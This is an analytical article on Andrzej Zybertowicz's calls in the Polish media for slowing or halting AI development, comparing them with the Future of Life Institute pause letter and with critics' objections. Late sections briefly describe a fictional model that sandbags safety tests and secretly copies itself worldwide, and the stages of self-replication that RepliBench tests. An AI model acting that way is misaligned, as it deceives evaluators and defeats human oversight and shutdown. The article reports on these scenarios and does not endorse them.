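# Andrzej Zybertowicz's calls in Polish media for a moratorium on advanced AI development

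## Who Zybertowicz is and what a moratorium on AI has to specify

Andrzej Zybertowicz (born 1954) is a Polish sociologist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń and a former adviser to President Andrzej Duda. He argues in the Polish press that companies and states are racing to develop artificial intelligence without enough safeguards. In June 2020 he proposed a moratorium on the acceleration of technology. Almost three years later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter that prompted worldwide debate about pausing AI.

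A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to an activity, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Someone who wants a six-month break in one kind of experiment and someone who wants a permanent worldwide ban are both asking for a moratorium, though they may disagree about nearly everything else. Most recent calls concern advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of their time and their planned successors. Zybertowicz's 2020 wording was broader, which is one reason to be careful about terms before comparing his position with others'.

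### Career, books and outlets

Zybertowicz worked in history and security before turning to technology. He studied history, specializing in archives, joined the university in Toruń in 1977, and earned a doctorate in historical methodology in 1985. In 1997 he completed his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, in sociology. According to a conference biography, Cybersec Forum's *Andrzej Zybertowicz*, he directed the university's Institute of Sociology from 1998 to 2006 and then set up a postgraduate programme in the sociology of internal security.

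In 2006 and 2007 Zybertowicz also advised the commission that vetted Poland's military intelligence services, according to his Warsaw Security Forum biography, *Andrzej Zybertowicz*. From July to November 2007 he was chief security adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński. He then became security adviser to the prime minister's twin brother, President Lech Kaczyński, and led the energy security team in the president's chancellery in 2009 and 2010.

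The dates of his work for Duda, who was president from August 2015 to August 2025, are less clear. Cybersec Forum listed him in 2017 as Duda's "social adviser", a title that in Poland normally means an unpaid one. Dziennik.pl's *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz*, the news site's running page of items about him, describes him as the president's adviser as early as December 2016 and as late as 18 September 2024. In June 2021 he was also an adviser to the head of the National Security Bureau, the office that supports the president on defence and security, according to Science in Poland's *Techno-enthusiasm is probably the most dangerous of modern ideologies, says sociologist* (2021), an article from the Polish Press Agency's science service. The sources found do not give the exact dates on which either post began or ended. They also include no announcement of a public post since Duda left office, so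 it is unclear whether he has held one.

Editors liked to mention these posts when they published his interviews. The posts did not make his proposals government policy, and no statement has turned up in which Duda or the Bureau endorsed a moratorium, so the calls are best read as his personal view.

His books on technology go back at least to *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("Suicide of the Enlightenment?"), a co-written book on how, according to its subtitle, neuroscience and new technologies devastate the human world. *Cyber kontra real* ("Cyber versus the real") came later. *AI Eksploracja* ("AI: an exploration"), from 2024, deals directly with artificial intelligence and consists of his answers to questions from Katarzyna Zybertowicz, who also writes press articles with him.

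His most regular outlet is *Sieci*, a conservative weekly from the same media group as the website wPolityce.pl, and he was still writing there in the autumn of 2026. Zybertowicz (2026), in *Wszyscy głupi jesteśmy!* ("We are all stupid!"), complained that the more scraps of information people absorb from the internet, the less they understand the world, and then discussed what AI is now doing to human understanding. Three weeks later Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz (2026), in *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital plague"), compared the shock that poorly controlled AI might cause with the Black Death. They wrote that the greatest threat is a technological race without sufficient safeguards, and that one has to keep repeating this until everybody is bored of it. A technological race here means competition among companies and states that penalises whoever slows down alone.

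He also gives interviews elsewhere, including one to the Italian daily *La Repubblica* in 2020 and one about AI to Dziennik.pl in September 2024. But Polish readers have probably met him more often as a political commentator than as a critic of technology. Of nine items about him on Dziennik.pl, dated from April 2016 to September 2024, two concern technology. The others cover subjects such as the Polish opposition, a French presidential election, an American strike on Syria and the alleged secret-police past of Lech Wałęsa, the Solidarity leader and later president. Readers may accept or discount his warnings about AI because of his politics, which have little to do with whether a moratorium is a good idea.

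Zybertowicz calls himself a techno-realist. He told Science in Poland that techno-sceptics want to fight technology, whereas he wants to prevent the harm that comes from its uncontrolled development. This position seems compatible with stopping some kinds of development and allowing others, but it doesn't specify which ones to stop, as a call for a moratorium must.

### Five terms to settle

A moratorium proposal needs to specify what activity stops, above what threshold and for how long, who enforces the halt, and what would end it. If it leaves any of these open, the parties can agree to it while meaning different things.

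The US government settled all five points in an earlier moratorium on biology research. In October 2014 it stopped funding new experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The moratorium covered federally funded research, and the threshold was a reasonable expectation that an experiment would make a virus more dangerous. Officials set no end date. The agencies that funded the work could enforce the halt simply by withholding money. The rule did not cover privately funded laboratories, which the government could only ask to join in. The halt ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before paying for them.

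AI is a harder case in almost every respect. Private companies do most of the work with their own money, so no grant agency can stop it by withholding funds. The dangerous property is also harder to name in advance, because AI developers often learn what a system can do only after building it, whereas a virologist can say which trait an experiment is meant to produce.

### The pause letter

The best-known attempt to write down terms for a pause in AI development is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, his research institute. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted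 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Erol Gelenbe, a professor at an institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences.

The signatories complained that AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

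The halt applies to training, the stage at which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. It does not affect the use of finished systems. The signatories wrote that most AI work could go on and that they wanted only "a stepping back from the dangerous race" towards bigger and less predictable models. They wanted research to concentrate on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute made the same point in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that products already on the market could stay there.

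Pausing training makes practical sense because large training runs need many specialised chips in a few places, and they happen before anyone can use or steal the result. But a pause on training does not stop harms from systems already in use. This matters for the letter's argument because one of the concerns it opens with is that machines will flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth". GPT-4 could already write propaganda, and it would have remained available during the pause.

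The letter sets the threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but does not define "powerful". In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test. Size usually means the number of adjustable values in a model, and a smaller model with better data or training methods can outperform a larger one. Outsiders could not have applied the size test anyway, because OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it, even in the technical report cited in the letter's footnotes.

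Capability tests don't solve the problem, because they work only on a model that has already been trained, and the moratorium was meant to prevent that training. Regulators have therefore tended to count the arithmetic operations in a training run, which a developer can estimate beforehand. But as methods improve, the same number of operations yields a stronger system, so a fixed limit lets through more capable models each year. These problems don't invalidate the letter, which was a public appeal and not a draft statute, but a lab that wanted to keep going could have argued in good faith that its next model fell below the threshold.

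The letter called for the pause to begin "immediately" and last "at least 6 months". Press coverage often treated this minimum as the whole demand, but the letter sets no maximum. It also gives no reason for choosing six months over three or twenty-four. A six-month pause might have changed little for some labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A lab can also spend a short pause buying chips and preparing data, then start a bigger training run on the day it ends.

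A moratorium has to specify who enforces it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter first called on the labs to stop voluntarily, in a pause that should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". A lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has reason to stop only if the others do too and it can check that they have. If the labs did not arrange this quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The institute used "moratorium" only for this compulsory version and called the voluntary one a pause, though both are moratoriums in the ordinary sense.

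This is the least detailed part of the proposal. The signatories did not name the governments, the penalties or the inspectors. They asked for new regulatory authorities and for the tracking of highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability", which is roughly what verification would need. But they wanted labs and policymakers to build this during the pause, so for the first months at least, nobody would have been able to check whether a lab was complying. No major lab announced a pause over the following six months, and no government imposed one.

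The letter can be read in two ways on what would end the moratorium. On the first reading, training resumes after six months, or after whatever longer period the labs agree on. On the second, the pause lasts until labs and independent experts have written and adopted the shared safety protocols that the letter asks them to develop during it. These protocols, checked by outside auditors, should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also states a more demanding principle, that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

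The signatories never wrote that training must stay stopped until the protocols exist, and they did not address what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. The second reading, a ban until the protocols exist, fits their argument better, because a dangerous race would still be dangerous after six months if nothing had changed. It would also have made the pause much longer, since no one in 2023 knew how to prove a large AI model safe to anything near the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The precedents in the letter's footnotes also support this reading. They are human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which includes the virus experiments of 2014, and in none of these cases did society simply wait six months. People who wanted a short break and people who wanted a conditional ban could both sign the letter, which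 helps explain why it gathered so many signatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In *Time* magazine that same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also demanded a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and a willingness to use air strikes to destroy any data centre that violated the ban. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, signed the letter.

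## What Zybertowicz asked to be halted, for how long and by whom

Zybertowicz is on record as asking for a moratorium once, in June 2020, when he wanted to stop the acceleration of technology in general. His later statements deal with AI far more directly, and in 2025 he called for an international agency to control it. But he did not ask for a halt in the publicly available parts of those statements.

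### The 2020 proposal

On 19 June 2020 the Italian daily *La Repubblica* ran an interview with Zybertowicz titled "Dear supporters of the Enlightenment, you have lost. Now it's our turn." Dziennik.pl reported on it the same day under the headline "I propose a moratorium on the acceleration of technology". According to the site's summary, he thinks the world is speeding like a car on a winding road and therefore has to stop.

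The demand in the headline differs from the one in the comparison. A driver who stops accelerating keeps moving at the same speed, unlike one who stops the car. Suppose AI developers use 100 units of computing power for their biggest project in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the year after. The second increase is larger than the first, so development is accelerating. A ban on acceleration would still let them go from 100 to 200 to 300, whereas a full stop would hold them at 100.

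The word "acceleration" may not convey exactly what Zybertowicz meant, though, because he was speaking to an Italian newspaper and the Polish phrase is probably a translation from the Italian. He may have meant something looser, for instance that technology should develop no faster than societies can adapt to it. Either way, he was asking for much more than a pause in one kind of experiment.

Zybertowicz called for a moratorium on the acceleration of technology in the first summer of the Covid-19 pandemic, when drug companies were trying to fit years of vaccine development into months. Taken literally, the moratorium would have covered that work too. It's hard to believe he wanted this, but the reported proposal lists no exceptions and gives no test for telling dangerous acceleration from the useful kind. It also doesn't single out AI, which ChatGPT would make a subject of everyday conversation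 more than two years later.

The reported proposal has no time limit or condition for lifting the halt, and it does not specify who would impose the halt. The call for braking in the summary uses the Polish verb *trzeba* (roughly "one must"), which takes no subject. Zybertowicz was advising a head of state at the time, which might suggest that he had the Polish government in mind, though Poland could have done little alone because the companies building the most capable AI systems were in the United States, Britain and China.

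### The pause letter and the 2024 interview

Zybertowicz was already known as an opponent of technology when AI became widely discussed. In *Przytulmy procesor!* ("Let's hug the processor!"), a humorous column from January 2023, Stanisławski (2023) called him a neo-Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The column grouped him with Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Stanisławski granted that such people had been warning about AI for a long time, but he could hardly imagine a more futile appeal. He doubted that humanity would voluntarily give up a fantastic new technology or that businesses would give up the savings. He saw no chance for the neo-Luddites or for any legal limits they proposed.

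Stanisławski's column is evidence of how one Polish writer saw Zybertowicz just before the debate about pausing AI began, but it is poor evidence of what Zybertowicz wanted, because it neither quotes him nor describes any of the legal limits.

The pause letter came two months later, and Perrigo (2023) reported on it for *Time* on 29 March in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. No record has turned up of Zybertowicz signing, endorsing or criticising it.

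The next account of Zybertowicz's views on the pace of AI comes from an opponent, Maciej Michalewski, who runs a recruitment software company and wrote a point-by-point answer to a talk he had watched by Zybertowicz. *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?* (Michalewski, 2024) attributes to Zybertowicz the view that humanity needs an AI catastrophe, "neither too strong nor too weak", to show it that AI development should be slowed. Michalewski warned that he was reproducing the professor's statements only "more or less accurately". Even in this account, Zybertowicz spoke of slowing AI and did not ask for a halt.

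On 18 September 2024 Dziennik.pl published an interview by Piotr Nowak under the headline "AI is destroying our lives". The introduction raises the question of whether the dystopia of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology gone wrong, is coming true. Neither the headline nor the introduction contains a call for a halt. The headline is a complaint about AI's present effects, which a pause on training new systems would not address. Someone with this complaint might well want limits on how companies use AI as much as on how they develop it.

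### The Skierniewice lecture

Zybertowicz was more specific about remedies in a lecture on 12 March 2025 at the academy of applied sciences in Skierniewice, central Poland. Paweł Sałek, a member of parliament, organised the event. Wójcik-Brzezińska (2025), in *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach*, covered the lecture for a local news site and interviewed him. Her headline quoted his appeal to the audience, "Let's cut off the techno-enthusiasts' oxygen!"

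Zybertowicz uses "techno-enthusiasm" to mean uncritical trust in technological development, and has called it the most dangerous ideology of today. His appeal, the most combative line in his reported statements on AI, is aimed at people who hold this outlook. It most naturally means that the public should stop giving them attention and credit, though he may also have meant money. Nothing in the report of the lecture links the phrase to stopping research or closing laboratories, even if it could easily be read that way.

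His actual proposal was urgent international regulation. "We no longer have time for debates," Wójcik-Brzezińska quotes him as saying. Without an institution on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency, he said, AI would slip out of control and lead to a catastrophe for civilisation. He credited the idea to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind. When she asked him in the interview whether regulating AI worldwide was possible at all, he replied that this always depends on political will and cited Hassabis again.

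The wording of these quotations may not be exact. The sentence about AI slipping out of control appears almost word for word in both the lecture and the interview, which suggests that someone edited at least one of them. The editors also added a note wrongly saying that Hassabis is not a Nobel laureate, five months after the Nobel committee announced his share of the 2024 chemistry prize. The main point is still probably reliable, since Zybertowicz made it twice and tied it to a named person and institution.

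Comparison with the atomic agency shows how far his proposal was from a moratorium. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to keep it from serving military purposes. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, check the operators' records and measure the material to keep states from secretly diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The agency does not stop countries from building reactors. If it finds a violation, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, but it has no force of its own.

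An AI agency on this pattern could therefore supervise either a halt, if governments had agreed on one, or rapid development under safety rules. With this comparison, Zybertowicz specifies what sort of body should oversee AI, but not what it should forbid.

The comparison also raises the problem of what to measure. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical material, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be advanced chips or the computing power used in training. Zybertowicz did not propose measuring either in the reported lecture or interview.

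He also told Wójcik-Brzezińska that AI can serve good ends, such as medical diagnosis and more efficient energy transmission. That remark fits regulation better than a complete ban, which would sacrifice those uses. Yet in the same answer he put the odds of getting through this phase of AI development without a catastrophe at one in a thousand. Anyone who believes that has a very strong reason to demand an immediate halt, so it is puzzling that he did not.

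### A treaty after disaster

About five years after proposing a moratorium, Zybertowicz wrote that AI is a problem partly because "we do not know" how we could stop the present digital arms race. The remark appears in *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii* ("What the 21st century is and will be in the field of new technologies"), an undated essay probably from 2025, since its scenarios begin in that year. He may still have wanted a halt when he wrote it.

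Zybertowicz's essay sets out three possible futures. In the one he thinks most likely, at about 60%, large technology companies block regulation and the world drifts into digital authoritarianism. In another, uncontrolled AI destroys humanity or strips people of what makes them human. He declines to give a probability for this outcome, but thinks it much more likely than the hopeful scenario, which he puts at about 3%. He calls all these estimates subjective.

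Governments bring AI under firm control only in the hopeful scenario, and they do it late. Between 2025 and 2040, a series of disasters, such as mass cyberattacks using AI, kills millions of people and discredits techno-enthusiasm. Citizens' movements press governments to act, and competition cases in the European Union and the United States break the monopolies of the big technology companies. Rival states realise they have come close to catastrophe and reach multilateral agreements. His example is an imagined United Nations treaty called "AI Ethics 2035".

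Even here nobody stops developing AI. From 2040 the new rules force companies to build "ethical AI", their profits fall and a recession follows. China and the United States divide the world into zones of influence in an AI cold war, but cooperate in identifying threats. Later in the century people use a corrected form of AI for long-term forecasting. The one specific prohibition on AI that Zybertowicz mentions is a ban on personalised echo chambers, meaning feeds that show users only what they already believe. This would restrict how companies use AI to select information, but not how capable their systems may become.

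The scenario is a forecast, so it doesn't show that Zybertowicz demands the treaty or wants the disasters. This matters for interpreting Michalewski's paraphrase of the 2024 talk. The essay confirms that Zybertowicz expects serious regulation only after a great warning shock, but he does not claim there that humanity needs one.

He also wrote that rational argument cannot overcome the disinformation, lobbying, polarisation and vested interests that stand in the way. If he is right, a moratorium proposed in a newspaper interview seems unlikely to succeed.

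### The 2026 column

In their *Sieci* column of 27 September 2026, Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz warned of an AI race without sufficient safeguards. They approached the subject through *A Distant Mirror*, the American historian Barbara Tuchman's book on the fourteenth century, which they praised as a study of how societies react to crises. The headline adds that AI, unlike the plague, is a human product, and that we live in a world of global interests and of games in which anything is allowed.

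These lines have conflicting implications. Unlike the plague in medieval Europe, a dangerous machine is something people could in principle decide not to build, but companies and states acting without rules are unlikely to make that decision together. The opening is the only part non-subscribers can read, and it contains no request for a halt and no mention of who should impose one.

The warning is compatible with a government either stopping the race until safeguards are ready or letting it continue while requiring safeguards along the way. The phrase "without sufficient safeguards" implies that enough safeguards would remove the greatest danger. This is the closest thing to an end condition in any of his statements, but somebody would have to decide what counts as sufficient before it could be used as one.

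### His proposals against the five terms

Zybertowicz is reported to have called for action on two occasions, in the 2020 interview and the 2025 lecture. The table compares both with the pause letter on the five terms a moratorium has to specify.

| Term | 2020 interview, as reported by Dziennik.pl | 2025 lecture, as reported by Wójcik-Brzezińska | Pause letter of the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
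| Activity | The acceleration of technology in general | AI, which he wanted regulated | Training of AI systems |
| Threshold | None given | None given | More powerful than GPT-4 |
| Length | None given | None given | At least six months |
| Enforcer | None given | An international agency like the atomic one | The labs, or governments if the labs fail to act |
| End | None given | None given | Open to two readings |

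Between 2020 and 2026, Zybertowicz's focus narrowed from all technology to AI and the race to build it. He also suggested a possible enforcer, but by then he was asking for regulation, so none of his proposals included both a halt and someone to enforce it. He never specified the threshold for a halt, how long it would last or what would end it, and the 2020 proposal did not make clear which laboratories it covered.

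His list of possible enforcers surprisingly omits the European Union. Poland has the most influence over foreign technology companies through the EU, because they must follow EU rules to sell their products there. The EU's AI Act had already been in force for seven months when he spoke in Skierniewice. The essay mentions the EU twice. In its hopeful scenario, competition cases in the EU weaken the big companies, and in its authoritarian one, those companies spend record sums on lobbying there.

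He had already looked to the EU on another subject in June 2022. According to Dziennik.pl, he said that Poland should spend billions of zlotys on starting an EU discussion about correcting the basic formulas of the democratic order, just as it spends billions on rockets and tanks. The site's summary does not mention technology.

Zybertowicz is not reported to have asked AI companies to stop voluntarily, which was the pause letter's first request. This is at least consistent with his view of the technological race, since such a race calls for rules that bind all competitors at once.

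## His reasons for slowing AI, and the objections to them

Zybertowicz believes that AI is arriving when digital technology has already weakened people's ability to understand what is happening to them. His case for slowing AI depends more on that belief than on any theory of what goals machines will have. The fullest objections come from Maciej Michalewski, the software executive who answered his 2024 talk.

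### A society that cannot see its own problems

Zybertowicz calls techno-enthusiasm the most dangerous ideology because he thinks it discourages people who might otherwise object. He told Science in Poland in 2021 that smartphone users think of the phone as a tool and don't notice that they have become its servants. He thought many middle-class people were making a similar mistake by welcoming automation, which he expects to eliminate most white-collar jobs. Techno-enthusiasts reply that new professions will replace the old ones. He answers, citing the economist Robert Skidelsky, that the old jobs will disappear before the new ones arrive, and that unrest in the interval could destabilise whole societies.

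He gives a more general reason in *Cyber kontra real*, his 2022 book of conversations with Jarema Piekutowski, who takes the role of a moderate technology enthusiast. *Wojna, której nie widać?* ("The war you can't see?"), a review of the book by Rosińska (2023), quotes him as saying that techno-enthusiasm feeds stories that undercut factual criticism of technology. Rosińska, a media scholar who works on disinformation, thought nobody could reject this argument. The mechanism is plausible, but the quoted passage doesn't show that techno-enthusiasm is "most dangerous", because it doesn't compare it with, say, militant nationalism. In *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*, Michalewski wrote that the claim made about as much sense as a priest declaring at Mass that it is evil to skip church. He added that techno-enthusiasts stop nobody from studying technology, and that Meta and X had released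 models for anyone to download and analyse.

In his essay for the 500th issue of the weekly *Teologia Polityczna Co Tydzień*, Zybertowicz extends the argument from individuals to civilisation. He writes that information technology has degraded the infosphere, the environment of information through which a society learns about itself and the world. He thinks the damage is so great that civilisation can no longer recognise and solve its own problems.

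His reasoning, pieced together from the essay, the book and the Skierniewice lecture, is roughly as follows. Social media companies earn money by keeping people in front of screens, and sensational or false material does that better than calm and accurate material. Overloaded readers, including politicians, get worse at judging what matters. A society that misjudges its problems can't solve them, and the digital revolution is one of the things it misjudges. In *Cyber kontra real* he applies this to the war in Ukraine, naming the poisoned infosphere as one reason the West failed to see Putin's intentions clearly and stop him earlier.

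The early steps have some support. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2018 that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. That counts against Michalewski's reply that free speech lets people neutralise harmful information quickly. His stronger objection is that Hitler and Stalin poisoned public knowledge far more thoroughly, and killed people who tried to correct it.

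The conclusion about civilisation is much weaker. In the interview with Wójcik-Brzezińska, Zybertowicz cited research in *Nature* as showing that the number of breakthrough discoveries has been falling for 50 years. The 2023 paper he probably meant found that the average paper had become less disruptive, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly steady. The decline he described also began decades before smartphones and social media.

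People have evidently noticed at least one of the problems that worry him. PC Format's *Wierzę nawet, że sztuczna inteligencja może stanowić zagrożenie dla całej ludzkości* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council about losing control of AI and asked for international oversight. Zybertowicz could answer that they have noticed the problem but not solved it. He also accepts in the essay that a few people can still diagnose what is wrong, but he doesn't explain how to identify them.

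He thinks AI makes all this worse because it may multiply other threats that people had hoped it would solve. His scenarios include cyberattacks that intensify psychological manipulation, epidemics of artificially induced mental illness, collapsing financial markets and fights between rival AI models. This may be the strongest part of his argument, since most of it doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. A hostile government or a careless bank could do the damage with a system that works as instructed. But this argument supports limits on the use of AI at least as well as it supports a halt to development.

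In *Cyber kontra real*, as in the 2020 interview, Zybertowicz calls for a "technological moratorium", which he also names the Great Slowdown. He says that without it nothing will stop the decline of liberal democracy, and that its purpose is to let humanity work out what is actually happening to the world. Rosińska explains that he wants technology held within fixed, conservative limits for at least as long as the recovery takes, not stopped completely. He compares these limits to the natural ones of the human body, such as memory capacity or the hardness of bones, and says that if technology shifts some of those, many other processes are disrupted. He also says people can no longer allow themselves progress in too many fields at once.

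A reviewer for the local news site miedziowefakty.pl admired the book and described its contents as conjecture bordering on certainty. Rosińska also recommended it. She found the idea of slowing down "radically rational", but thought the question of who would control it, and with whose consent, was much closer to fantasy. She hoped for a second volume with concrete advice for individuals and societies.

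### The 10% risk and the aircraft

In June 2024, Michalewski added a note saying that Zybertowicz had replied to him on X and that he had answered the reply. Neither a recording of the talk nor the text of the reply has been found, so the only possible sources for Zybertowicz's answers are Michalewski's loose paraphrase and Zybertowicz's other statements.

According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz said that at least 10% of researchers see a serious risk of AI eliminating humans, then remarked that no aircraft manufacturer would release a model with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The first figure is a share of researchers, while the second is a probability. If one researcher in ten put the risk at 10% and the other nine put it at zero, the average estimate would be 1%.

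Either man may have garbled a better-known version. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that half the AI researchers in a survey gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. They asked whether readers would board a plane if half its engineers gave those odds of a crash. A larger survey of 2,778 researchers later that year had similar results. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

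Michalewski objected that nobody had calculated the 10% and that probably nobody could. He is right that the researchers were guessing about machines that didn't exist, whereas engineers can estimate an airliner's risk from component tests and the record of millions of flights. But aviation rules require manufacturers to prove that a new airliner is safe, and a manufacturer who told regulators that the crash risk was incalculable would not get permission to fly it. Michalewski gives no reason why AI companies should be free of that burden, and this matters more to the dispute than whether the figure is 10% or 5%.

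A halt could be justified even if the risk were far below 10%. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight, and nobody would stop an industry for that. The case for a halt therefore depends on whether the risk is substantial or negligible, and the arguments behind the estimates matter more to that question than how many people make them.

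Michalewski complained that Zybertowicz gave no such arguments, but the Polish economist Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics has given them. In *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* ("The best of all possible worlds"), Growiec (2025) points out that nobody fully understands or controls what happens inside modern AI models, which keep getting more capable, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI more capable than people would act for humanity's long-term good. He concludes that people would probably lose control of such an AI, and that this could well kill everyone. A critic can accept the premises and still doubt the conclusion, because not knowing how to guarantee a good outcome doesn't make a bad one likely.

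Michalewski thinks the outcome would probably be good. He argues that humans protect most other species, and that a higher intelligence should understand the value of life even better. He adds that AI relies on information, so it should prefer a diverse world. But he concedes that when humans wiped out species, it was mostly through thoughtlessness. This resembles an example he attributes to Zybertowicz, in which an AI trying to cut its maintenance costs proposes removing oxygen from the atmosphere to slow corrosion.

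He calls the example absurd because people always build safeguards into risky technologies, as Manhattan Project physicists did when they studied the dangers of the first nuclear test. Zybertowicz's main complaint is that the technological race leaves AI with too few safeguards. Experiments can partly settle this disagreement by measuring how often models pursue a goal by forbidden means and how often their developers notice.

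Zybertowicz's own numbers are no better founded than the 10%. He put the odds of avoiding a catastrophe at one in a thousand and referred readers to his books for the reasoning. In the essay, he refused to estimate the chance of AI destroying or dehumanising humanity, which comes close to Michalewski's objection. But he gave figures for his other two scenarios, and if the three cover every possibility, those figures imply a chance of about 37% for this one.

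### Whether AI is different in kind

Michalewski objects that every generation has had dangerous technologies, such as work with viruses, nuclear energy, new chemicals and even global finance, and that people have always kept them from destroying humanity. Zybertowicz, by his account, answered that AI is different because people can copy digital technology without limit, no other technology can replicate itself, and digital technology reaches every layer of social life.

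Michalewski found counterexamples to each point. Bacteria and viruses in laboratories replicate extremely well, and transport, energy, manufacturing and money also reach every part of life. The examples show that AI is not unique in these respects, but they do little to weaken the case for slowing it. Laboratories keep dangerous microbes under strict containment because the microbes copy themselves, and the American moratorium of 2014 applied to work on some of them.

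Zybertowicz's claim would be stronger if it said that AI combines features that earlier technologies had separately. Viruses spread but cannot plan, and electricity grids reach everyone but don't copy themselves. Growiec's essay illustrates what the combination might look like with a story about a fictional model called OnionAI. The model plays down its abilities in safety tests, gets released, and copies itself to 1,442 locations in 112 countries, some of them hostile to each other. It leaves most copies switched off to avoid suspicion. No single government could then shut it down. The story shows what Growiec fears, but it is not evidence that a real system would behave this way.

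The two men also disagreed about whether it matters that AI systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot trace in detail how the systems reach their results. Michalewski replied that human brains are black boxes too, and that a system can be safe without being transparent. Both points are true, but people have thousands of years of experience with human brains, and nobody can run a million copies of one. Opacity makes it harder to find out whether an unfamiliar kind of mind is safe.

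Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves bear directly on this dispute. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published a set of them called RepliBench, which breaks the task into stages such as obtaining money and computing power, acquiring the model's own files and surviving attempts to remove it. It would also help to know how many hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same few models, since a fault in one model could disrupt them all at once. The downloadable models that Michalewski welcomed support Zybertowicz's side because their makers cannot recall them, although outsiders can study them.

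### What a delay would cost

Michalewski's most emotional argument concerns medicine. He wrote that techno-pessimism means looking into the eyes of a child dying of cancer and admitting that we are not doing everything we can, because we have terrifying visions of the future. He credits technology with most of the gain in human life expectancy and hopes that AI will speed up the search for cures and for clean energy from nuclear fusion.

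Zybertowicz doesn't deny AI's medical uses, but he argues that the digital revolution as a whole has done civilisation more harm than good. He says information overload and the pressure to publish have degraded science. He also told Wójcik-Brzezińska in March 2025 that no AI model had yet made a scientific discovery on its own. That argument no longer holds, because AI systems have since proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades.

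The harm a halt would do depends on what it stops. The Great Slowdown would restrain technology in general, so Michalewski's objection applies directly, because medicine would slow too unless Zybertowicz made an exception. A halt confined to training the most powerful general-purpose systems, as in the pause letter, would leave existing diagnostic tools in use and let specialised medical research continue. It would still delay some cures if more powerful general systems turned out to be better at finding them.

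A rough calculation can compare the deaths a halt might cause with those it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths and that a one-year halt would postpone this benefit by a year. The delay would then cause three million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the halt would have to lower the probability of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused. That is a small reduction, so anyone who takes extinction seriously will probably accept the delay. But a halt that merely postponed the danger by a year would cause the same three million deaths without lowering the probability of extinction.

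The assumption that a year's halt delays cures by a full year may also be wrong. New drugs spend years in clinical trials, and faster discovery doesn't remove that wait. Records of how long AI-designed drugs take to reach patients, and which stage holds them up, would allow a better estimate than either man has offered.

Michalewski is less hostile to limits than his image of the dying child suggests. He says he is "absolutely not an advocate of zero oversight" and wants company managers and governments to take responsibility for secure laboratories and procedures. He thinks oversight should be as light as possible, and development as fast as possible while remaining safe. He doesn't explain which should take priority when speed and safety conflict, which is when people propose a moratorium.

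### Whether anyone could stop it

According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz was asked twice at the talk why he was pessimistic about controlling AI when humanity manages to control biological weapons. He talked about chemical weapons instead. Michalewski, who opposes slowing AI down, considered this an evasion because germs, unlike poison gas, multiply.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent than the question implied. The 1972 convention against them has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria had used sarin in 2017, four years after joining. Most governments also gave up little by renouncing weapons that are hard to control on a battlefield. A country that stops developing AI may give up income,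 scientific progress and military strength, so it has more reason to cheat.

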